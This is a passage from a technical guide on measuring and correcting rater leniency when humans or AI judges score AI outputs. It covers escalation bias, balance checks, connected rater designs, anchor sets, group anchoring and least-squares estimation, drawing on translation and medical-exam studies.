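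Some AI judges now work in a similar way. In *JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026), a cheap judge called JEV picked the better of two answers and passed the pair to GPT-6 when its confidence was below a threshold. GPT-6 received 31% of the 1,610 test pairs, including 25% of those from RewardBench and 65% of those from JudgeBench, a benchmark on which JEV was much weaker. As a result, JudgeBench's share rose from 17% of all pairs to about a third of those that reached GPT-6. These judges picked winners rather than giving scores, but the same rule in a scoring system would give the second judge a similarly unusual set of outputs.

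Raters who choose their own outputs cause the same difficulty. Winsteps' *Nested facet designs*, part of the manual for a program discussed below, gives an example from exams, where weaker candidates may choose to write about a day at the zoo and stronger ones about relativity. It concludes that the analyst needs information from outside the data.

When two raters score the same output, its quality cancels from the difference between their scores, so shared outputs still allow a fair comparison of leniency when a manager escalates on a hunch. The comparison can mislead, though, if one of the two scores triggered the escalation. Suppose two raters are equally lenient, quality and noise each have an SD of 1, and the 20% of outputs with the lowest scores from the first rater go to the second. The first rater's scores for these outputs average 1.98 below the overall mean. Half of that gap is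 noise, so the second rater's scores average only 0.99 below the mean, which makes the second rater look about one point more lenient.

The simplest remedy is to also send the second judge some randomly chosen outputs and compare the judges on those alone. A statistical model of all the first judge's scores, including those that led to no escalation, can also correct for the selection, because the rule used only recorded scores. *Principled missing data methods for researchers* gives the general condition, which Rubin called "missing at random". Under this condition, whether a value is missing may depend on the data we have, but not on the missing values themselves.

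### Balance checks

If the assignment was random, the slices should be similar in everything that the raters themselves didn't influence. Four comparisons are usually easy to make:

- the share of outputs from each source model
- the share on each topic
- the average length
- the average of an independent automatic score

The automatic score should come from a metric or AI judge that scored every output, isn't one of the raters under study, and wasn't used to assign outputs to raters. If the assignment depended on topic, the other comparisons should be made within each topic.

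Chyn and colleagues describe two formal tests. One checks whether each feature, taken separately, differs between examiners by more than chance would explain. The other checks whether the features together predict the examiners' apparent leniency. The second test is better at finding imbalances that are correlated with leniency, but it can miss others.

The size of the differences matters as well as the test results. Suppose ten raters score 100 outputs each, and the automatic score has an SD of 1. By luck alone, the average automatic score of each rater's outputs would vary between raters with an SD of about 0.1. If the actual SD is 0.3, something other than luck accounts for an SD of about 0.28, and the assignment was probably not random. A single failed test is weaker evidence, because with four independent checks at the usual 5% level, a random assignment fails at least one 19% of the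 time.

Passing doesn't prove that the assignment was random either. With 50 outputs per rater, a 5% test misses a real difference of 0.4 SD between two slices about half the time. Larger slices solve that problem, but the test still can't detect differences in quality that the automatic score doesn't capture. If the score's correlation with quality is 0.5, it accounts for a quarter of the variation in quality, and the other three quarters could be badly unbalanced. For example, a supervisor who sends outputs with subtle factual errors to one rater might leave topic, length and source model perfectly even. Chyn and colleagues therefore want the main argument for random assignment to rest on how the institution assigns cases, with the tests as support.

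### Finding the connected groups

To compare raters when we can't rely on how outputs were assigned, we need outputs that more than one rater judged. The link between two raters can be indirect. If raters A and B both judged one output, and B and C both judged another, we can compare A with C through B.

To see which raters such chains connect, draw a dot for every rater and every output, with a line from each rater to each output they scored. Then find the *connected components*, meaning the separate groups of dots that lines join together:

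1. Choose any rater and mark them.
2. Mark every output that a marked rater scored.
3. Mark every rater who scored a marked output.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there is nothing new to mark. The marked dots form one component.
5. If any raters remain, choose one and start again with a new mark.

The design is connected if the first component contains every rater. Each version of an AI judge should count as a separate rater, since an update can change its leniency. The search should use the data that remain after cleaning, because dropping one careless rater may remove the only link between two groups.

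With thousands of outputs, it is easier to draw only the raters and join any two who rated the same output. *Fixed-Effect Regressions on Network Data* (2016) does this with teachers, joining any two who have taught the same student.

Here are four raters and six outputs:

| | Output 1 | Output 2 | Output 3 | Output 4 | Output 5 | Output 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rater A | 7 | 8 | | | | |
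| Rater B | | 6 | 5 | | | |
| Rater C | | | | 5 | 4 | |
| Rater D | | | | | 6 | 8 |

Starting from A, we mark outputs 1 and 2, then B (who also scored output 2), then output 3, and there we stop. Starting again from C, we mark outputs 4 and 5, then D, then output 6. The design has two components. Under the additive model, both of these solutions reproduce all eight scores exactly:

| | Leniency of A, B | Quality of outputs 1, 2, 3 | Leniency of C, D | Quality of outputs 4, 5, 6 |
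|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solution 1 | +1, −1 | 6, 7, 6 | −1, +1 | 6, 5, 7 |
| Solution 2 | +2, 0 | 5, 6, 5 | −2, 0 | 7, 6, 8 |

We get from solution 1 to solution 2 by adding 1 to the leniency of A and B, subtracting 1 from the quality of every output they scored, and doing the opposite for C and D. This leaves every predicted score unchanged, as with the two raters in the first section, and any other constant would work as well as 1.

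In solution 1, outputs 2 and 6 tie for best, while in solution 2, output 6 is two points better than output 2. Differences within a component are the same in every solution, so in both of these A is two points more lenient than B, and output 2 is one point better than output 1. MacKay and colleagues count one free constant for each component. Setting the zero point determines one of them, so a design with five components leaves four gaps between components unknown.

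### Group anchoring

Facets, John Michael Linacre's program for fitting many-facet Rasch models (covered in a later section), automatically searches for separate groups. Winsteps' *Subset reconnection*, another part of the manual, gives an example with four judges and seven examinees. Two judges rated Anne, Betty and Chris, and the other two rated the remaining four examinees. Betty got the highest marks, but her judges may have been lenient. Facets warns that the data may contain two "disjoint subsets".

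After the warning, the program still prints an estimate for every judge and examinee. Winsteps' *Subset connectedness* explains that these estimates are only one of infinitely many equally likely solutions. Someone who ignores the warning could easily mistake them for a real comparison between the groups.

To get a single answer, the user can add an assumption called *group anchoring*, which sets every group's average to the same value. Anchoring the examinees assumes that the groups were equally able, while anchoring the judges assumes that the panels were equally severe. Facets generates the lines of code for either option, but pasting them in adds no new ratings, so the answer still depends on the assumption chosen.

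In AI evaluation, the outputs take the place of the examinees, and anchoring them is centring at the level of groups. Let $\hat{q}_i$ be the quality of output $i$ in any one of the equally good solutions, $\bar{q}_g$ the average of these values in its group, and $\mu$ the average that we assume all groups share. The anchored estimate is

$$\hat{q}_i - \bar{q}_g + \mu$$

In the example with six outputs, this puts output 2 at 0.67 above $\mu$ and output 6 at 1.00 above, whichever solution we start from. The unknown constant cancels, just as leniency does in ordinary centring, but so does any real difference in quality between the groups. If every group contains just one rater, the result is the same as centring each rater's scores. Facets uses a different scale, so its numbers would differ, but it makes the same assumption. Larger groups reduce the effect of luck, because the average covers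 every output in the group.

Sick (2013), in *Rasch Measurement in Language Education Part 7*, discusses a contest in which 51 students gave speeches in three rooms, each with its own panel of three judges. Scores in room 3 were much lower. The organisers awarded the prizes on raw scores, which, as Sick points out, amounts to anchoring the judges, or treating the panels as equally strict. One strict judge can lower the average of a panel of three, whereas it would take about six weak speakers to lower the average of a room of 17 by a similar amount. If the organisers assigned both speakers and judges to rooms at random, anchoring the speakers, or treating the rooms as equally able on average, is safer unless speakers vary more than about 2.4 times as much as judges, since $\sqrt{17/3} \approx 2.4$. But if they filled the rooms by class or level, anchoring the speakers could remove a real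 difference in ability between rooms.

In another of Sick's examples, about 120 students took a speaking test on one of three topics, which they drew from a canister. The draw gave each topic to around 40 students, so it was reasonable to assume that the three groups were equally able on average. With the students anchored, topic 3 came out slightly harder, as students and teachers had expected, but the adjustment was large enough to change at most two final grades.

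*Group Anchoring in Rater‐Mediated Assessments with Sparse Designs and Rater Effects* (2026) tested the method in simulations and on 13 raters' scores for 75 high-school musical performances. Anchored estimates for students correlated with those from a fully connected design about as well as estimates from partly connected designs did. Estimates of rater severity were less stable. The correlation for students is better evidence for the overall ranking than for the gap between groups. For example, if two groups of equal size differ by half an SD in true quality, anchoring removes the whole difference, but with no other error the estimates still correlate at 0.97 with true quality.

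Winsteps also suggests inventing ratings for the missing combinations and giving each a tiny weight, such as 0.01. This stops the warning, but when no real ratings link two groups, the invented ones alone determine the gap between them, however small their weight.

### Links that only seem to connect raters

Raters often score several criteria, such as accuracy, fluency and helpfulness. It is tempting to think that two raters who both score accuracy have something in common to compare. In the example with Betty, all four judges used the same five criteria, and Facets still found two subsets. To see why, add a term $c_k$ for how harshly raters score criterion $k$ in general:

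$$y_{ijk} = q_i + b_j + c_k + e_{ijk}$$

With more criteria, each rater gives more scores to each output, but no output gains a second rater. We can therefore still add a constant to $b_j$ for every rater in one group and subtract it from $q_i$ for every output in that group without changing any predicted score on any criterion. A graph with dots for criteria would wrongly appear connected, because every rater would have a line to "accuracy". In an analysis with three facets, the Facets program avoids this by joining two ratings only if they match on two things, such as the rater and the examinee.

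Shared prompts don't connect raters A and B either, if A scores one model's answers and B scores another's. Shared source models can connect them, but only with an extra assumption. In Winsteps' *Subset connection demonstration*, 32 people each wrote three essays, with a different rater marking each of a person's essays. No essay had two raters, but Facets still treats all 12 raters as connected because its model gives each person a single ability across all three essays. With AI models in place of people, the assumption is that A and B saw equally good samples of each model's work, apart from luck and any task differences the analysis allows for. This amounts to random assignment within each source model, so a rule that escalates weak outputs would violate it.

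An AI judge that scores every output connects all the raters, but the comparison depends on the judge being equally lenient towards each rater's set of outputs. Several of the judges in Sunkavalli's essay study were harsher on strong work. Such a judge would make raters with strong sets look more lenient than they are.

### When the connection is weak

Passing the component search only means that at least one chain joins each pair of raters. *Mixed-Effects Methods for Search and Matching Research* (2023), which studies workers and firms, describes jobs that would form a separate group if their only link to the main group were removed.

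Two teams of raters might each score 1,000 outputs but have only one output in common. The comparison between the teams then depends entirely on the scores for that output, and if a rater misread it, every comparison between the teams will be wrong by the same amount. A later section works out how precise such links are. These weak points can be found by deleting each shared output in turn and repeating the search, then doing the same with each rater. If a deletion splits the design, the comparison between the resulting groups depends on the deleted output or rater.

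Wind and Jones (2018), in *The Stabilizing Influences of Linking Set Size and Model–Data Fit*, found that estimates for examinees and tasks changed little with fewer links between raters. Estimates for raters were also fairly robust, but more sensitive to the reduction. A team that wants to know how lenient each rater is therefore needs more shared outputs than one that only wants to rank the outputs.

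## Planning shared outputs before the rating starts

With a fixed number of scores, scoring some outputs more than once means scoring fewer outputs overall. Four raters with time for four scores each can cover 16 outputs once, 4 outputs four times, or something in between. There are five common ways to assign the 16 scores, and they protect different comparisons.

### Every rater scores everything

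In a *fully crossed* design, all the raters score all the outputs:

| | Output 1 | Output 2 | Output 3 | Output 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rater A | x | x | x | x |
| Rater B | x | x | x | x |
| Rater C | x | x | x | x |
| Rater D | x | x | x | x |

Every output's average then contains the same four leniencies. Constant leniency can't affect any comparison between outputs, so nobody has to estimate it.

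Huang, Yu and colleagues (2026) used this design in *Too Late to Prune*, an experiment on teamwork. They gave 148 three-person teams a product-design task and varied when each team could use a language model. Four experts scored every proposal, and teams that had the model early averaged 0.36 points more than teams that got it late. If the experts' leniencies had averaged zero but ranged from −1.37 to +0.94, every team's average would still have been the same as with four equally lenient experts. With only one expert per team, two equally good teams could have scored 2.31 points apart, more than six times the difference between early and late access.

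The protection depends on complete data. If the harshest of these experts skipped one team, that team's average would rise by 0.46 points, which is more than the effect under study. Full crossing also doesn't correct errors that the raters share. Huang and colleagues also had a panel of ten language models judge the teams' work, and the panel's ratings showed the benefit of having AI but not the disadvantage of getting it late. A pass mark still depends on how lenient the panel is as a whole.

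The main drawback is coverage. Our four raters get through only 4 outputs, a quarter of what they could score separately.

### One rater scores every system's answer to a prompt

A team that only wants to rank systems can manage without any shared outputs. Suppose systems M and N each answer eight prompts:

| | Prompts 1–2 | Prompts 3–4 | Prompts 5–6 | Prompts 7–8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rater A | M, N | | | |
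| Rater B | | M, N | | |
| Rater C | | | M, N | |
| Rater D | | | | M, N |

The 16 scores now cover 16 outputs. Each rater scores M and N on the same prompts, so any constant leniency cancels out of the difference between the two systems. This is the "pseudo-side-by-side" grouping that Riley and colleagues recommend for translation.

The design doesn't remove differences in rater leniency from comparisons between prompts that different raters scored, such as prompts 1 and 8. Adding a third system later is also awkward, because the same raters have to come back and score its answers to the same prompts.

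Knowles and Lo (2024), in *Calibration and context in human evaluation of machine translation*, reject this design as infeasible. They worry that annotators will tire of seeing the same sentence repeatedly, especially when the systems produce similar translations. Fatigue is a real risk, but Riley and colleagues' professional raters worked this way with 13 to 15 systems, and the rankings were more stable as a result.

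### Overlap between neighbours, or at random

In a *rotating* design, each rater shares some outputs with the rater before and some with the rater after. The last rater links back to the first, so that one broken link doesn't split the group:

| | 1 | 2–3 | 4 | 5–6 | 7 | 8–9 | 10 | 11–12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rater A | x | x | x | | | | | |
| Rater B | | | x | x | x | | | |
| Rater C | | | | | x | x | x | |
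| Rater D | x | | | | | | x | x |

This design covers 12 outputs and makes them all comparable once we estimate and remove the raters' leniencies. Comparisons are least noisy between neighbours. Comparing A with C means going through B or D, and each extra link adds noise.

With *random double rating*, each output goes to two raters drawn by chance:

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
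| Rater A | x | | x | | x | | x | |
| Rater B | | x | x | | | x | | x |
| Rater C | x | | | x | | x | x | |
| Rater D | | x | | x | x | | | x |

This covers 8 outputs, but a team can also have two raters score a random sample of its outputs and one rater score each of the rest. The shared outputs link many different pairs of raters, so no comparison needs a long chain. The team can also estimate the noise from how far two raters disagree about the same output. A small random sample may leave a rater unconnected to the others, so it helps to run the component search before the rating starts.

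The choice matters most when there are many raters. *There's More to Groove than Bass in Electronic Dance Music* used a rotating design with 99 raters and 198 musical samples. Each rater judged four samples, sharing two with the previous rater and two with the next. We can use the additive model to calculate how precisely this plan and others would let us compare raters, given the same total of 396 scores. In the last column, the noise in a single score is set to 1.

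| Plan | Samples covered | Error in comparing two raters' leniency (SD) |
|---|---|---|
| No shared samples | 396 | No comparison possible |
| Rotating overlap | 198 | 1.0 for neighbours, 5.0 for raters on opposite sides of the ring |
| Random double rating | 198 | About 1.2 for a typical pair |
| Two samples that everyone scores, plus two of each rater's own | 200 | 1.0 for every pair |

So a long ring is a poor way to compare distant raters. Evidence from the many-facet Rasch model, a relative of the additive model covered later, is less clear. DeMars, Shapovalov and Hathcoat (2023), in *Many-Facet Rasch Designs*, compared linking patterns with two raters per examinee and a constant number of ratings. Standard errors were higher when raters shared one examinee with each of many colleagues than when they shared many examinees with two colleagues. The additive model predicts the opposite,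 and it isn't obvious why the results differ. The differences in standard error were small, though, especially for the examinees.

Their other result agrees with the table. When most examinees had only one rater, the standard errors were smallest if all raters also scored a common set. DeMars and colleagues recommend this for teams that can't have everything rated twice.

### One anchor set for all raters

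That common set is an *anchor set*. With two anchors, our four raters cover 10 outputs:

| | Anchors 1–2 | 3–4 | 5–6 | 7–8 | 9–10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rater A | x | x | | | |
| Rater B | x | | x | | |
| Rater C | x | | | x | |
| Rater D | x | | | | x |

Anchors protect comparisons between any two outputs, whoever scored them and however the outputs reached the raters. The simplest correction subtracts each rater's average on the anchors, $\bar{y}_{jA}$, from all of that rater's scores:

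$$y_{ij} - \bar{y}_{jA} = q_i + e_{ij} - (m_A + \bar{e}_{jA})$$

Here $m_A$ is the mean quality of the anchors and $\bar{e}_{jA}$ is the rater's average noise on them. Unlike the slice mean in ordinary centring, $m_A$ is the same for every rater, so it can't affect a ranking.

What remains is the noise. With $k$ anchors it has a variance of $\sigma_e^2/k$, and the correction makes comparisons across raters more accurate only if this is smaller than the variance of leniency:

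$$k > \frac{\sigma_e^2}{\sigma_b^2}$$

If the noise has an SD of 1 and leniency an SD of 0.5, correcting for leniency with four anchors leaves as much error as not correcting at all. Sixteen anchors would halve the error that leniency causes, from 0.5 to 0.25.

The WMT translation competition tried anchors in 2022 and called them "calibration sets". For each of six language pairs, the organisers randomly selected up to 100 translated segments and asked every annotator to score them in the same order, in addition to their other work. Knowles and Lo analysed the results for the 8 to 17 annotators per language pair who finished the set and then scored more segments.

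They suggest taking the mean and SD for z-scoring from the calibration set, so that the mix of systems in an annotator's own batches can't distort the z-scores. A set of 100 segments is small and may not be typical, but WMT had sometimes z-scored single batches that were no larger.

The share of work spent on calibration depends on how much each person rates afterwards. The median English–Chinese annotator scored another 3,600 segments, so the calibration set took up about 3% of the work. For English–Japanese the median was 800, and the share was 11%. Ten English–Czech annotators scored only the calibration set, so their roughly 1,000 scores did not benefit the ranking. Anchors therefore suit a small team with a lot to rate better than a large group whose members each rate a little.

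The calibration sets also showed problems that no leniency correction can fix. One English–Japanese annotator never scored below 52 out of 100, while most others went below 25. Another used only the five values from 83 to 87. The rank correlation between pairs of English–Japanese annotators' scores ranged from −0.10 to 0.69, with a median of 0.25. Adjusting two annotators' scores to the same average doesn't make the scores interchangeable if the annotators barely agree on which translations are better.

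### Medical examiners who marked the same films

The most thorough work on common anchors comes from the medical exams described earlier. Students go through a series of stations, each with one task and one examiner. Yeates's team films a few students at each station and asks every examiner for that station to mark the same films. A statistical model then estimates the mark each group of examiners would have given the same student.

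In the earlier Keele exam, 73 of 96 examiners marked four films each. Yeates and colleagues estimated that the same student would have averaged 18.6 out of 27 with the harshest group of examiners and 20.5 with the most lenient. That gap is 1.3 times the SD of the students' ability. The adjustment moved 45 of the 113 students by at least half an SD. In the later exam, Yeates and colleagues found that the adjustment changed only one pass/fail result but moved 27% of students up or down by at least a tenth of the ranking.

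Differences between schools can be larger. Yeates, Maluf and colleagues (2024), in *Inter-school variations in the standard of examiners’ graduation-level OSCE judgements*, ran the same six-station practice exam at four UK medical schools. Examiners marked three films per station. On these films, the most lenient school averaged 19.96 and the harshest 16.52, a difference of 16.3% of the scale. Using one pass mark for all four schools, the researchers compared the failures before and after adjustment:

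| | Failed on raw scores | Failed after adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| School 1 | 1 (4%) | 5 (21%) |
| School 2 | 9 (39%) | 2 (9%) |
| School 3 | 3 (18%) | 2 (12%) |
| School 4 | 0 (0%) | 5 (22%) |

Adjusting the scores changed the number of failures only from 13 to 14 among 87 students, but eight students went from fail to pass and nine from pass to fail. Comparing only the overall failure rates would miss nearly all of these changes. The students and examiners were volunteers, and the exam didn't count towards anything, so the schools may differ less in their real exams. The estimates are also imprecise, since the adjusted scores had a 95% margin of error of 1.16 points, which is larger than the median adjustment of 1.10.

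### How many anchors are enough

Studies seem to disagree about how many anchors are needed. In simulated data, Wind and Jones found that estimates based on 3, 6 or 8 linking performances per rater correlated at 0.99 to 1.0, which suggests that three are enough. Yeates, McCray and colleagues (2022) report those figures in *Determining the influence of different linking patterns*, but found lower correlations when they deleted film scores from the earlier Keele exam and recalculated each student's adjustment. Adjustments based on three films had a median correlation of 0.93 with those based on all four, compared with 0.85 for two films and 0.52 for one.

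Even these numbers are too favorable to the smaller sets, because each set is part of the full four. A fairer test compares two pairs of films with none in common. In that test, the adjustments correlated at only 0.41 to 0.62, so many students would have received quite different adjustments if the researchers had chosen different films.

Much of the disagreement probably comes from researchers correlating different quantities. An estimate of someone's performance depends mostly on the performance itself, so it can stay nearly the same when the links between raters get worse, but an adjustment depends only on the estimated leniency, so any error in the links affects it fully.

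Neither study could show whether adjusted scores were closer to the truth. Yeates and McCray (2024), in *Investigating the accuracy of adjusting for examiner differences*, simulated exams in which they knew every student's true performance. The standard version had 60 students, four groups of 12 examiners, 12 stations and four films per station, and 80% of the examiners marked the films. In some versions, two of the examiner groups belonged to a stricter school. That school also had stronger students, so the two schools' raw averages matched and hid the difference in strictness.

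| Difference between schools (% of scale) | Change in average error after adjustment | Students whose scores became more accurate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | +2% | 49% |
| 5 | −17% | 59% |
| 10 | −44% | 75% |
| 20 | −71% | 92% |

When there was no difference between schools, the adjustment did slightly more harm than good. It increased the error by 22% with two films and half the examiners taking part, and reduced the error by only 6% with eight films and all the examiners taking part.

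The researchers call this surprising, but their settings explain it. Individual examiners' leniency had an SD of 1.40 points, so the average leniency of a group of 12 had an SD of about 0.40. The random error in a single score had an SD of 2.35. A group gave about 38 film scores, and some of its examiners gave none, so the estimate of its leniency was off by about 0.43. The adjustment therefore replaced an error of about 0.40 with one of about 0.43.

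Often only one rater scores each slice of AI outputs, so that rater's leniency doesn't average out with anyone else's. With the same SDs of 1.40 and 2.35, three anchors per rater would be enough for the correction to add no more error than it removes, and a dozen would cut the error from 1.40 to about 0.68. If a panel scores each slice, leniency averages out across raters, leaving less for anchors to correct.

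Yeates and McCray advise exam boards to use the films to measure the differences between sites first. They suggest keeping the raw scores and training the examiners when sites differ by 5–10% of the scale, and considering adjustment at 10–20%. This advice is more cautious than the table, where adjusting for a 5% difference helps, but in an exam with 18 stations the same adjustment increased the error by 6%.

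### Choosing and placing the anchors

Anchors should cover the range of quality that raters will see. WMT chose its calibration segments at random, but Knowles and Lo suggest that it may be better to choose them by hand and include human translations and outputs from both strong and weak systems, using automatic metrics to identify which systems are strong or weak.

If the shared outputs are all excellent, a rater who is harsh only on weak work will look ordinary on them, even if the links between raters are stable. In Myford's (2000) *Strengthening the Ties That Bind*, all raters of an English speaking test scored six benchmark tapes as well as their normal workload. Links between raters were most stable for the highest-scoring tapes and least stable for the lowest-scoring ones. This may be partly because outputs near the top of the scale leave raters little room to differ. Wind and Jones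 found that the position of the linking set on the scale made little difference to their estimates for examinees and tasks.

The same goes for topics. If a rater may be strict on medical answers and generous on travel, each topic needs its own anchors. Twenty anchors spread over five topics leave four per topic. If the noise has an SD of 1, they measure a rater's average leniency with an error of about 0.22, but the leniency on any one topic with an error of 0.5. (AI judges may need different numbers, which a later section covers.)

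Anchors work best when raters can't tell them from other outputs. They should appear in the same interface and format, shuffled into the normal queue, without labels or special instructions. More raters also complete anchors when they are part of normal work. In the earlier Keele exam, Yeates and colleagues built the films into the afternoon sessions, where 90% of examiners marked them. Morning examiners could mark them online over the next three weeks, and 63% did. Including the films made each afternoon session 40 minutes longer.

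Drift can't be detected if all the anchors come in the first week, so it is better to spread them out and repeat some later. Since the output hasn't changed, a change in its score must come from the rater. Small drifts are still hard to detect. With 20 repeated anchors and a noise SD of 1, the change in a rater's average has an SD of 0.32 by luck alone, so a drift of less than about 0.6 is hard to tell from noise. Some raters are also much noisier than others. In a few WMT calibration sets with five to seven repeated segments, most annotators' two scores typically differed by 5 points or less out of 100, but for some the median difference was as high as 29.

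Raters may remember an output they have scored before and repeat the old score, which would hide any drift. Giving all raters a fresh set of anchors each month avoids this, but it only shows whether one rater has drifted relative to the others. If everyone becomes more lenient together, the team can detect it only with old anchors or trusted reference scores. Pass marks also require reference scores, because anchors without them only put the raters on a common scale, which may itself be too lenient.

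### Whether raters treat anchors like their other work

The method assumes that a rater is as lenient on the anchors as on the rest of their slice, but there are good reasons to doubt this. Raters who recognise an anchor may take more care over it or give it a safe, middling score. In the medical exams, examiners saw the anchors on film and the other students in person, which may have affected how leniently they scored each. A rater whose slice is unlike the anchors may also apply a different standard to it.

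The evidence on the first two worries is fairly reassuring, at least for averages. Some examiners had already marked the filmed students in person, so Yeates and colleagues could compare their live and film scores for the same performances. The averages differed by 0.16 points out of 27 in the earlier exam and by 0.28 in the later one, although single scores in the later exam often differed by several points. These examiners knew they were marking films for a study. However, they may have remembered the performances, which could have brought their two sets of scores closer together.

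Delay didn't seem to matter either. Examiners who marked the films online scored them much like those who marked them during the exam, and those who waited longer were no further from the average score.

In the WMT data, Knowles and Lo compared each annotator's scores on and off the calibration set by eye. Annotators mostly kept to the same range and habits, such as clustering their scores around a few points on the scale. Those who scored many batches also had similar averages on the calibration set and overall. Where the averages differed, it was impossible to tell whether the annotator's scoring had changed or the other translations differed in quality.

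A team can check this by having two raters both score some ordinary outputs as well as the anchors. Suppose rater A is 1 point more lenient than rater B on 25 anchors but only 0.1 points more lenient on 25 ordinary outputs. With a noise SD of 1 per score, the difference between these two estimates has an SD of 0.4, so a gap of 0.9 is unlikely to be due to chance. The anchors would then poorly reflect how these raters score ordinary outputs, and the team should base the correction on the ordinary outputs or choose anchors that resemble them more.

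## Estimating leniency from shared outputs by least squares

Subtracting each rater's average on an anchor set only works if every rater scored the anchors. In other designs different pairs of raters share different outputs, and some raters are linked only through a third. *Least squares* handles all of these designs by estimating every output's quality and every rater's leniency at once. It picks the values that make the total squared error as small as possible:

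$$\sum_{(i,j)} (y_{ij} - q_i - b_j)^2 \quad \text{with} \quad \sum_j b_j = 0$$

The first sum includes only observed scores, so missing scores are not a problem as long as the design is connected. The condition on the right fixes the zero point.

### Three raters and five outputs

Suppose three raters gave these scores:

| | Output 1 | Output 2 | Output 3 | Output 4 | Output 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
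| Rater A | 8 | 9 | 7 | | |
| Rater B | | | 5 | 6 | |
| Rater C | | | | 7 | 9 |

A and B both scored output 3, and A gave it 2 points more. B and C both scored output 4, and C gave it 1 point more. So A is 2 points more lenient than B, and C is 1 point more lenient than B. Subtracting 2 from A's scores and 1 from C's puts everything on B's scale. The qualities are then 6, 7, 5, 6 and 8, and the two scores for each shared output agree. If the leniencies must sum to zero, they become +1 for A, −1 for B and 0 for C, and every quality goes up by 1.

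Centring gives a different answer. The raters' averages are 8, 5.5 and 8, so A's scores become 0, 1 and −1, B's become −0.5 and 0.5, and C's become −1 and 1. Outputs 3 and 4 each get the average of their two centred scores.

| | Output 1 | Output 2 | Output 3 | Output 4 | Output 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw average | 8 | 9 | 6 | 6.5 | 9 |
| Centred | 0 | 1 | −0.75 | −0.25 | 1 |
| Least squares, on B's scale | 6 | 7 | 5 | 6 | 8 |

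Centring ties outputs 2 and 5 and puts output 1 above output 4. Least squares puts output 5 one point above output 2 and ties outputs 1 and 4. The results differ because centring treats raters A and C as equally lenient, since they have the same average, while least squares estimates from the shared outputs that A is one point more lenient than C.

This example fits exactly because it has seven scores and seven free unknowns (five qualities and three leniencies, less one for the zero point). Real data usually have more scores than unknowns, and the shared outputs disagree about how lenient each rater is. At the best compromise, two conditions hold:

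- Each output's quality is the average of its scores after subtracting the raters' leniencies.
- Each rater's leniency is the average of that rater's scores after subtracting the outputs' qualities.

A program can start with all leniencies at zero and alternate between the two conditions until nothing changes. Stopping after one round only compares each rater with the average score for the same outputs, which in the example puts A 0.08 points above C instead of 1. The gap is too small because each rater's own score is part of the average, and on outputs that nobody else scored, the rater is compared only with themselves. MacKay and colleagues avoid the repetition by substituting the first condition into the second. This leaves one equation per rater, so a dozen raters need only a dozen equations even if they scored thousands of outputs.

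Outputs with a single rater have no effect on the estimated leniencies. If A had given output 1 a 3 instead of an 8, A's leniency would still be +1, and the estimated quality of output 1 would drop by 5. This is why an unusually good or bad slice doesn't distort a rater's estimated leniency the way it does with centring.

When some outputs have more than two raters, the pairwise differences need different weights. *Fixed-Effect Regressions on Network Data* shows that an output with $r$ raters should count $1/r$ towards the comparison of each pair of those raters. An output with two raters gives its one pair a weight of 1/2, and an output with four raters gives each of its six pairs a weight of 1/4. Equal weights would give outputs with many raters too much influence and make the estimates noisier.

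### How precise the comparisons are

The comparison of A with C runs through B:

$$\hat{b}_A - \hat{b}_C = (y_{3A} - y_{3B}) + (y_{4B} - y_{4C}) = (7 - 5) + (6 - 7) = 1$$

It uses four scores. If the noise in each score is independent with variance $\sigma^2$, the estimate has a variance of $4\sigma^2$. If A and B shared ten outputs, and B and C shared another ten, each bracket would be an average over ten outputs and the variance would fall to $0.4\sigma^2$. For a chain in which the raters in link $l$ share $k_l$ outputs that nobody else scored, the general formula is

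$$\text{variance} = \sum_l \frac{2\sigma^2}{k_l}$$

The link with the fewest shared outputs adds the most variance to a chain. For example, a chain with one link of 100 shared outputs and a second link of only one has a variance of $2.02\sigma^2$, nearly all of it from the second link.

Extra paths reduce the variance. Suppose A and C also both score a sixth output. This direct comparison has a variance of $2\sigma^2$, against $4\sigma^2$ for the route through B. For two separate paths with variances $V_1$ and $V_2$, the best weighted average has a variance of

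$$\frac{V_1 V_2}{V_1 + V_2}$$

which here is $1.33\sigma^2$. Least squares finds the weights automatically, giving two thirds to the direct comparison and one third to the route through B.

Variances combine in series and in parallel by the same rules as electrical resistances, so each score can be treated as a resistor of one unit. *Entry-Specific Matrix Estimation under Arbitrary Sampling Patterns* (Chen, Xi and Yu, 2024) proves that this works for any pattern of missing scores. The variance of the predicted score that a rater would give an output is $\sigma^2$ times the resistance between that rater and that output. If the noise is normally distributed, no other unbiased method does better. Similarly, the variance of the estimated difference in leniency between two raters is $\sigma^2$ times the resistance between them. In the ring of 99 raters described earlier, raters on opposite sides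 are 49 links apart one way and 50 the other, and each link of two shared samples has a variance of $\sigma^2$. The combined variance is $(49 \times 50/99)\sigma^2$, or about $25\sigma^2$, which gives the SD of 5 in that table.

A comparison between outputs also includes the noise in their own scores. In the example, output 5 beat output 2 by one point, but the variance of that difference is $6\sigma^2$. If the noise has an SD of 1, the difference has an SD of 2.4, so a one-point lead is very weak evidence that output 5 is better.

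Correcting for leniency can therefore make this comparison worse. The raw difference between outputs 2 and 5 includes the leniency gap between A and C, which has variance $2\sigma_b^2$ if the two raters' leniencies are independent. The correction replaces this gap with an error of variance $4\sigma^2$, so it helps only if the variance of leniency is more than twice that of the noise. With ten shared outputs per link, it helps if the variance of leniency is more than a fifth that of the noise.

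Large datasets can be weakly connected too. *Fixed-Effect Regressions on Network Data* applies the method to 11,945 elementary school teachers in North Carolina, who were all connected, but only weakly, through the students they had in common. A standard approximation that uses only each teacher's direct links gave standard errors about 40% too small on average.

The estimated teacher effects also varied too much, because estimation error added to the real differences. The same happens with raters. If the estimated leniencies have an SD of 1.0 and their standard errors are around 0.6, the raters' true leniencies have an SD of only about 0.8. (Regularized versions, such as the one in *Ridge Estimation of High Dimensional Two-Way Fixed Effect Regression* (2026), pull uncertain estimates towards zero, as do the hierarchical models in the next section.)

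### What the assignment may depend on

Least squares doesn't need random assignment. Besides the additive model and a connected design, it needs the noise in each score to average zero given who scored what:

$$E[e_{ij} \mid \text{assignment}, q, b] = 0$$

The assignment of outputs to raters may depend on output quality and rater leniency, but not on the noise in individual scores. A manager could send all the best outputs to the most lenient rater, and the estimates would still be right on average. Chen and colleagues likewise allow the pattern of gaps to depend on the true values but require it to be independent of the noise.

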